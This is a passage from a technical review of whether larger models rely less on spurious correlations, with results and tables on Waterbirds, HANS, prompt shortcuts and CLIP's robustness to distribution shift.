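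The results can be used to compare network sizes before and after correcting the last layer. The figures are worst-group accuracy, except for MetaShift Animals, where they are worst-class accuracy. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in which the background is correlated with the breed.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, 21M | Ordinary classifier, 1.1B | Group-balanced, 21M | Group-balanced, 1.1B |
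|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 73.9% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0% | 76.8% | 54.5% | 74.2% |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 76.6% |

The larger network did better in every comparison. On Waterbirds, group balancing shrank its lead from 20 points to 6, so the small network's features already contained most of the necessary information about birds, but the ordinary classifier used it poorly. With balancing, the lead stayed near 20 points on cats and dogs and grew from 6 points to 15 on the one-to-one version of Spawrious. On both datasets, the larger network's features seem to have been better.

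Larger networks were worse at concentrating their attention on the bird in Waterbirds images. These networks split an image into patches and give each patch an attention weight, which affects how much the patch contributes to the result. In DINOv3, a newer family, the smallest network had 76.7% of its last-layer attention inside the box around the bird, compared with 57.7% for a network with 6.7 billion parameters. Rammohan and colleagues found the same tendency in all five families of networks that had learned from images alone.

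They used this finding to combine the two networks, with the small DINOv2 choosing which parts of the image to crop and the large one turning the crops into features. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.8% to 95.3%, though the combination beat the large network alone on only three of the five benchmarks. The large network attended to the bird less than the small one did but still classified the worst group far better, so attention to the background is an imperfect guide to how much a network relies on it.

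*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports smaller gains from network size on a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appears on its matching background. It applied its own method for removing background information to networks pretrained on captioned images. Increasing network size helps less when a method already removes much of the background's influence. From the smallest to the largest network, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.0% for CLIP and from 92.4% to 95.6% for SigLIP 2, a similar family from Google. The middle-sized networks already had most of the gain.

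The evidence least favorable to larger models comes from Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 models that match images with text, without fine-tuning, on CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead. The rank correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

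These models also differed in their training data and design, so Sarridis and colleagues compared pairs that differed only in size. The larger model's worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars. Individual changes on UrbanCars ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. The average drop there was due to the nine pairs from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, in which the larger model did worse by an average of 14.9 points. In the other 17 pairs, it did better by an average of 1.5 points.

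These results are zero-shot, so they reflect spurious correlations the models learned in pretraining and don't show how the same models would respond to fine-tuning on biased data.

### How the studies fit together

The studies differ in several ways at once, and the table lists the main ones. Its last column shows the effect of a larger model on the worst group.

| Study | Training objective | Starting weights | Balancing | Zero training error? | Effect of size |
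|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | reweighted loss | random on CelebA; frozen pretrained features on Waterbirds | groups, by weights | yes, in large models | harmful |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | ERM | as above | none | yes, in large models | little; poor at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | ERM | as above | groups, by subsampling | yes, in large models | helpful |
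| Pham and colleagues | ERM | pretrained | none | at or near zero | helpful on Waterbirds and MultiNLI; flat on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | random | none | at or near zero | flat |
| LaBonte and colleagues | ERM on balanced classes | pretrained | classes, by the best method for each dataset | yes in larger models, except on MultiNLI | generally helpful |
| LaBonte and colleagues | ERM or weighted loss | pretrained | none, or an unsuitable method | yes, in larger models | flat or harmful |
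| Rammohan and colleagues | linear classifier on frozen features | pretrained | none | not reported | helpful |
| Rammohan and colleagues | last-layer retraining | pretrained | groups | not reported | helpful |
| Sarridis and colleagues | no further training | pretrained | none | does not apply | inconsistent |

Zero training error does not determine whether larger size helps or hurts. In the 2020 experiments, large models fitted every training example whether the researchers balanced the groups by reweighting or by subsampling, but size hurt with reweighting and helped with subsampling.

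Pretraining is the other major difference. Pham and colleagues show this most directly. They trained the same architectures on the same objective with and without pretraining, and size helped only the pretrained networks. But a larger pretrained network usually has better features as well as more parameters. To find out which of these helps the worst group, researchers could fine-tune networks of different sizes whose pretrained features perform equally well on group-balanced data.

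## Language models: rare counterexamples and shortcuts in prompts

Larger pretrained BERT models did better on MultiNLI's worst group, perhaps only because they were better at language in general. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found a more specific cause. Pretrained models learned from a small number of training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as the background does in photos of waterbirds on land.

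The shortcut in this case was shared words. In MultiNLI, when every word of one sentence also appears in another, the first is usually labeled as following from the second. But "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists". HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, contains many cases like this one. The researchers also trained models to recognize whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The shortcut there is to assume that questions with the same words have the same meaning. PAWS, a test set of 677 pairs, includes questions whose words have been swapped around so that the meaning changes.

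They fine-tuned BERT in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on ten times as much text. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random start | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
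| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, the larger version of BERT scored 8.9 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger version of RoBERTa scored 3.0 points higher. Pretraining on ten times as much text raised the smaller size's score by 11.6 points, so pretraining data mattered more than parameter count here. On PAWS, neither model size nor the amount of pretraining text made a consistent difference.

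### Removing the counterexamples

MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which one sentence uses only words from the other but does not follow from it. To test whether such pairs mattered, Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that shared the most words from among those labeled as not following. Accuracy on HANS dropped for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models were close to random guessing, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop.

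That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 exact counterexamples, so pairs that share most of their words probably helped too. HANS has three kinds of misleading pair, and BERT base did best on the kind that makes up 85% of the 727 counterexamples. It scored 75.8% on that kind, but only 59.1% and 52.7% on the others.

BERT learned something from its counterexamples that carried over to new ones, whereas the large reweighted image models of 2020 memorized their rare examples. BERT needed more than 15 passes through the data to fit its training counterexamples. Its accuracy on new counterexamples kept rising until about the tenth pass, while average accuracy levelled off around the fifth. Stopping training at that point would lose part of the benefit. Tu and colleagues left open why pretrained models do not overfit these few examples.

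PAWS improved so little partly because its counterexamples are harder to learn from. When the researchers trained directly on about 12,000 pairs from each test set, models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long. The Quora training set also has only 247 counterexamples. Training on related datasets at the same time raised BERT base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS, but most of this gain disappeared when the researchers removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from rare patterns in its training set but doesn't help it extrapolate to patterns missing from that set.

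### How large models retain rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a reason why size might help a model learn from rare examples. They began with a small linear network trained on a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. The network compresses each input into $N$ numbers, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer from them. If task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and its $j$-th feature contributes $\lambda_{k,j}$ to the answer, the feature's utility is

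$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

They proved that the network with the lowest loss keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. Suppose one task supplies 95% of the examples and another supplies 5%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with $N = 4$ will not learn the rare task however much data it trains on, but one with $N = 5$ will start to learn it.

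A network that has room for the rare task must still remember it from one example to the next. In the simplest case, a single neuron serves two tasks. A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, by an angle $\theta_0$, and each common example then turns it back. After $G$ common examples, the share of that angle still left is

$$\frac{\theta_G}{\theta_0} \approx (1 - 2\eta)^G$$

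where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, only 13% is left after 100 common examples. In a wider network, the common tasks soon have almost no error left, so their updates become too weak to erase anything.

The researchers tested this by withholding the rare task for many steps, 1,280 in one case, and then supplying the missing examples in a single batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks lost almost everything they had learned from one batch before the next arrived, while wide networks kept enough for the next batch to add to it.

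Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models, with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with examples of one of two invented tasks. They gave each of 100 random tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the first task, each example showed two of these tokens, followed by a third that indicated whether the first had the lower value. The second task was to add the two values and keep the last two digits. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them reserved for testing. The training examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

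Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They also improved on the reserved examples, so they had learned something general about the task. The researchers also measured how far ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. The average overlap was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and nearly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

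Huang and colleagues see memorizing as a step towards learning the rule, because a model that retains individual examples for longer can combine them, whereas in the 2020 theory memorizing replaces learning the rule. They also point out that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

### Rare tasks and minority groups

Minority groups resemble rare tasks in that a few examples have to influence a network trained mostly on others. But in the toy model, each task has its own features and each example has a label identifying its task, so learning a common task never produces a wrong answer on a rare one. In Waterbirds, however, the water backgrounds that help a network classify 1,057 waterbirds mislead it on 184 landbirds.

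This conflict can reverse the effect of weak updates. In Huang and colleagues' model, little error left on the common tasks helps the rare task, because nothing then overwrites what the network has learned from rare examples. By contrast, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of a shortcut, the network learns the core feature less well when the majority has little error left, because majority examples could have taught it that feature too.

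The toy model also draws fresh data at every step, so it has no fixed set of rare examples to memorize, unlike a network trained repeatedly on the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. The OLMo experiment is closer to the waterbird case because its 5,000 training examples can recur, but it still has no shortcut that competes with the right rule. A better test would add a cue to the comparison task, such as a token that indicates the right answer 95% of the time, and measure whether larger models still learn the hidden values.

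Tu and colleagues' counterexamples are much more like minority groups, because they contain the shortcut but not the label that usually goes with it. Huang and colleagues' results make it plausible that larger models learn more from such examples, but they don't show that a larger model will rely on the core feature when a shortcut is available.

### Shortcuts planted in prompts

Language models can also learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Early evidence on this kind of learning was less favorable to larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes.

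In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten examples with correct answers, in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. For instance, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he was wrong to take it, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer that he was right. Small models guessed at random. Accuracy fell below chance in models trained with more than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models could use neither the odds nor the outcome, while larger ones could use the outcome.

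*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell as model size increased, then rose again with further increases. GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts that contained four labeled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added a meaningless word or sentence to the examples with one label, then added it to test inputs with the other label. A model that used the shortcut would mislabel those inputs. The word or sentence had little effect when it appeared only in the prompt or only in the test input.

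The researchers concluded that larger models rely on such shortcuts more. Averaging their figures for Meta's OPT models over four datasets gives more mixed results.

| OPT model | Accuracy without shortcut | With misleading word | With misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
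| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

With the misleading word, the largest model lost 19 points of accuracy and the smallest lost 9, but nearly all of that difference arose between the two largest models. With the misleading sentence, they lost 33 and 30 points respectively, and the largest model remained more accurate than the smallest. A model that starts with higher accuracy can also lose more. The smallest GPT-2 model, whose accuracy was already at chance level, lost almost no accuracy with the misleading word.

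Tang and colleagues report the same trend for a second type of task, extracting a film director's name or a departure date from a sentence. Their figures contradict this, because the 13-billion-parameter OPT model lost less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one in all four comparisons.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have little trouble with the original contest tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini were mostly near-perfect on Hindsight Neglect and another contest task with misleading examples. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. When models were asked to predict students' grades, longer reasoning could shift them from sensible features to spurious ones, but adding worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

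Newer tests still find models that follow misleading prompts. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions on science, mathematics and history, each preceded by examples that consistently apply a false rule. The wording hints that the rule is, for example, somebody's personal theory. They counted how often models gave the true answer rather than the one the false rule implies, ignoring all other answers. This rate was 27.6% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 24.1% for the one with 14 billion, although the larger model scored 72.3% on a standard test of learning from prompts, compared with 44.9% for the smaller. Among leading models, the rate was 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 44.8% for Kimi K3 and 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

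The decline with size is only 3.5 points, and the leading models differ in too many ways to be compared by size. A false rule also differs somewhat from a spurious feature. The examples in Hindsight Neglect have correct answers that two rules can explain. These examples have wrong answers, and a model that follows them might be doing what it seems to have been asked to do. The results do show that a model can get better at learning from prompts without getting better at rejecting a bad one.

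*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested an even simpler shortcut. The prompt contained eight descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat", and the model had to label a description of a dog. Six models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% right. Liu reports the largest effect in the largest model, Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% with balanced labels to 0%. But Qwen3-8B lost the most mainly because it started with the highest accuracy, and four of the five smaller models also fell to 0% or 1%.

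At least one of these models still contained the right answer. Liu decoded the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and got "dog" almost every time, whichever prompt the model received, but later layers overrode it. Similarly, the image networks whose last layer gave the bird too little weight contained information that their output did not reflect.

### Why both findings can hold

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI repeatedly goes through hundreds of counterexamples, and the model can lower its loss on them only by learning something other than the shortcut. The prompts in Hindsight Neglect and in Tang and colleagues' experiments contain no counterexamples, so they are like a training set with empty minority groups. Such a training set doesn't favor the core feature over the shortcut, however large it is.

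One way to see the difference is to treat the model as weighing two rules against each other. This is a simplification of a theory in which learning from a prompt works like Bayesian inference:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{core} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{core})} \prod_{i} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{shortcut})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{core})}$$

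The first fraction on the right compares how plausible the two rules were before the prompt, and the product compares how well they predict the prompt's labels. Suppose a model detects the planted word with 99% accuracy but judges a review's sentiment with only 80% accuracy. Each example that fits both rules multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 0.99/0.80, so four of them raise the odds by a factor of 2.3. One counterexample multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.80, which divides them by 80. A small model that fails to detect the planted word gains no evidence for the shortcut, so it can appear more robust.

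Experiments show that one counterexample in a prompt can greatly affect a model's performance. In Liu's test, changing one of the eight labels from "cat" to "dog" raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%. Wei and colleagues found that adding one worked example stopped the decline on all four tasks where PaLM's accuracy still fell steadily with size, though accuracy at the largest size often remained poor.

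The Bayesian explanation is incomplete, however. Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of nonsense words, which should contain little evidence about the task, and models still gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Liu attributes this to models restricting their answers to the labels they have seen in the prompt. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) proposes a different theory, in which small models focus on the most important features while larger models cover more features and are therefore more easily distracted by irrelevant ones.

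On several of the contest tasks, larger models followed the prompt less closely than smaller ones. When a prompt redefined π as 462, for example, larger models were more likely to keep using the ordinary value. In the equation, this corresponds to a rule so plausible beforehand that a few examples could not outweigh it. Whether a larger model adopts a shortcut from a prompt should therefore depend on both what it learned in pretraining and the examples in the prompt.

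Training can also teach a model when to distrust a prompt. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on pairs of prompts with the same question, one in which the demonstrated rule applied and one in which it did not. This raised the rate of true answers by 9.2% on average and improved ordinary learning from prompts. Earlier fine-tuning methods, which used only examples the model should follow, had lowered the rate by as much as 15 points.

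## CLIP's robustness and where it comes from

OpenAI's CLIP can classify images without any examples of the task. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns each piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ equal to 32,768, and for each image tries to pick out its own text from all the texts in the batch. The loss for this matching task is

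$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the vector for image $i$, $v_i$ is the vector for its text, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss falls as each image's vector moves closer to that of its own text than to the others. A second term does the same in reverse, matching each text to the right image. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

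The same comparison works as a classifier, and changing the task only requires changing the text. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, gives the example of telling dogs from cats. The text encoder processes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model predicts the label whose text vector is closer to the image's vector.

### Effective robustness

Researchers have built several alternative test sets for ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

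Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually also have higher accuracy on these shifted sets, so a high score on a shifted set doesn't by itself mean that a network is unusually robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use a measure that corrects for this. They first fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet networks. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

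$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet is 76.2% accurate there and 64.3% accurate on ImageNetV2. If that is typical, $\beta(76.2\%)$ is 64.3%. The best CLIP model also gets 76.2% on ImageNet but 70.1% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. A larger ImageNet network that got 84% on ImageNet and 73% on ImageNetV2, exactly as the curve predicts, would beat CLIP on ImageNetV2 but have an effective robustness of zero.

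### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

Radford and colleagues compared these two models, which have the same accuracy on ImageNet, on the other test sets too.

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP, no training on the task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
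| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted datasets, including two made from video frames, by up to 75%. The ImageNet-A result exaggerates CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101, because the dataset's creators chose images that a closely related model misclassified.

These tests also measure more than reliance on spurious correlations. A network might fail on a sketch of a banana because it relied on the kitchen counter in most banana photographs, or because it was never trained on sketches. The web contains plenty of sketches, paintings and sculptures, so CLIP may do well on some of these sets because it was trained on similar images.

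*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage generally disappeared on synthetic shifts, where researchers alter existing images by computer. It also suggests that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets may explain some of the advantage on natural shifts.

### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues then kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a logistic regression on its features, using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. It fell on the other four shifted sets in the table, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R), and hardly changed on the two video datasets.

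Average accuracy on the shifted sets therefore fell only slightly, but nearly all the gain in effective robustness disappeared. Most of that loss came from the higher ImageNet score, which raises the accuracy the curve predicts on shifted data. For example, CLIP improved on ImageNetV2, but the gap between its ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores widened from 6.1 to 9.5 points. The ResNet-101's gap was 11.9 points.

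Another comparison by Radford and colleagues avoids this complication. A classifier fitted to 16 images per class matched the original CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. They asked whether the fitted classifiers were relying on spurious correlations in ImageNet, but said they had no confident answer.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Spuriosity Rankings*. With help from human annotators, they identified 630 features across 357 ImageNet classes that often accompany a class without defining it, such as water around an otter. They then ranked the images in each class by how strongly these features appeared, and compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images.

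All 89 models the researchers tested did worse on images without the spurious features, typically by 10 to 30 points. CLIP used without training on ImageNet had the highest effective robustness. Here, effective robustness means accuracy on the lowest-ranked images beyond what accuracy on the highest-ranked ones predicts. CLIP's advantage dropped significantly after the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its features on ImageNet. The paper's results suggest the opposite of its introduction, which describes CLIP as the most biased kind of model.

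The image encoder did not change in this experiment, so the loss came from how the new classifier weighted the encoder's features. Fitting the last layer to unbalanced data seems to have increased reliance on spurious features, the opposite of the effect of retraining it on balanced data.

Training every layer of CLIP on ImageNet doesn't remove its robustness completely either. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than the originals but still significantly more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks.

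### Captions, parameters and the amount of data

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in several ways, so its robustness could come from its captions, its size, the amount or kind of data, or the lack of training on ImageNet. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They could then train one network to match images to captions and another to predict class labels, using the same images and the same ResNet-50 image encoder.

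The table gives accuracy for some of these networks, including some trained on a fraction of the images.

| Network | Trained on | Images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
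| ResNet-50 | labels | 60% | 41.2% | 33.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | labels | 100% | 40.5% | 32.3% | 19.1% | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

The network trained on captions falls between the 30% and 40% label networks on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. It does slightly worse on ImageNet-Sketch and slightly better on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no general advantage in robustness. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million pairs, raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to as much as 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness.

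The same table allows a small test of parameter count. When both networks were trained on all the images, the ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 on every test set. But a ResNet-50 trained on 60% of the images had about the same ImageNet accuracy as the ResNet-18 trained on all of them, and did worse on three of the four shifted sets. The larger network was therefore no more robust than the smaller one when their accuracy was similar. This is only one pair of fairly small networks, but the result agrees with Fang and colleagues' report that the size and architecture of OpenAI's CLIP models did not affect their effective robustness.

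More data of the same kind also raises accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They conclude that the size of CLIP's training set helps explain its accuracy on ImageNet but not its unusual robustness.

They also ruled out CLIP's prompts and its contrastive training as sources of its robustness. In more than a hundred tests of different prompts, some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Other contrastive methods, applied to ImageNet images without text, produced little or no effective robustness.

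### Changing the source of the images

The remaining possible cause was the training images themselves. To test their effect, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. A CLIP model trained on all of it was 37.9% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets.

To build a comparison model with no language model, they first trained a network of the same architecture on the YFCC images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, so its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. An ImageNet-Captions classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would average only about 14% on the four shifted sets in the table, judging by the networks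 with ImageNet accuracies just above and below 35.7%.

*Interpreting CLIP* found the same contrast in a wider set of models. CLIP was robust when pretrained on any of six web-based collections, which ranged from about 12 million to about two billion image-text pairs, but not when trained on ImageNet-Captions.

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training data. But YFCC differs from ImageNet in content as well as variety, so their experiment doesn't establish that variety alone is responsible. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined this by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web. Each source supplied 5 million to 15 million image-text pairs.

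No source was best for every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. All the models used the same image encoder, so its parameter count cannot explain these differences.

Variety in the training data is not enough to explain robustness. Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, one of the wider web collections. The resulting models were less robust than models trained on 15 million pairs from the better source and more robust than those trained on the worse one. Robustness moved smoothly between these two levels as the share of each source changed. Using all 30 million pairs also gave intermediate robustness, as did averaging the outputs of two separately trained models.

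Robustness therefore depends on which images the training set contains and how they relate to the test. Mixing sources could still make sense for someone who doesn't know which shift a model will face, since the best source for sketches was not the best for ObjectNet.

### Training without ImageNet

Not training on ImageNet also contributes to CLIP's robustness, since fitting a classifier to ImageNet removed most of the gain. But classifying from text is not enough, because the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions also classified from class names and were no more robust than ordinary networks.

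Training on the task's classes doesn't necessarily eliminate robustness either. Fang and colleagues trained their YFCC classifier to predict ImageNet's classes, and it remained about as robust as CLIP. Its training images came from YFCC rather than ImageNet, so it could not learn correlations that hold only in ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues make a similar argument, but add that a model can still exploit a spurious correlation that appears in both its pretraining data and the test data. Two later test sets, CounterAnimal and COVAR, are used to check CLIP for such shortcuts.

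CLIP therefore shows that a large model trained on varied data can be more robust to some distribution shifts than an ordinary ImageNet network of equal accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the number of parameters caused this robustness.

### CLIP on Waterbirds

Images from the web often show waterbirds on water, so CLIP could have learned the Waterbirds shortcut during pretraining. One ImageNet-Captions photograph of a duck has the tags "lake", "water" and "bird". A network that learns to match such images with their text benefits from recognizing both the water and the duck.

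Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on the dataset. Changing only the background from water to land lowered its accuracy on waterbirds from 88.3% to 70.1%, and changing it from land to water lowered its accuracy on landbirds from 99.1% to 90.5%. The background alone can't explain the 29-point gap between landbirds and waterbirds over land, because CLIP was also better at recognizing landbirds in general.

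The researchers' own version of CLIP relied on the background much more. When the background didn't match the bird, its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 48.1% on waterbirds and from 71.7% to 38.8% on landbirds. They then changed how the model combined information from different parts of an image, and started from pretrained encoders. The drops shrank to 2.0 and 4.1 points, although the image encoder had the same basic architecture. A model can therefore become much less sensitive to backgrounds without becoming larger.

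*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) compares CLIP models of different sizes, again without training them on Waterbirds.

| CLIP image encoder | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 36.6% | 55.6 points |
| ResNet-101 | 90.0% | 33.6% | 56.4 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.8% | 47.0% | 41.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.1% | 34.0% | 54.1 points |
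| ViT-L/14 | 87.3% | 25.7% | 61.6 points |

The gap did not shrink with size, and the largest network, ViT-L/14, had the lowest worst-group accuracy. But the table is weak evidence that size causes harm. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are almost the same size and differ mainly in how finely they divide an image, and their worst-group accuracies were 13 points apart.

The two papers also report very different accuracies for CLIP. Ranasinghe and colleagues measured a lowest group accuracy of 70.1% for OpenAI's CLIP, far above every worst-group figure in the table. They gave the model three possible classes, while Zhang and Ré used two, and the wording of the class descriptions may also have differed. Neither paper establishes the cause of the gap, so a single zero-shot score on Waterbirds is weak evidence about CLIP in general.

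Results on other datasets were mixed too. Moving from the ResNet-50 to the ViT-L/14 lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 74.0% to 62.1%, but raised it from 39.1% to 72.0% on a dataset that combines two collections of small photographs.

### Training a classifier on CLIP's features

Zhang and Ré also trained classifiers on the fixed features of these two CLIP models. The table gives worst-group accuracy. An adapter is a small two-layer network that adjusts the features. The contrastive version also brings together images of the same class that CLIP had placed far apart. It does this without group labels for the training images.

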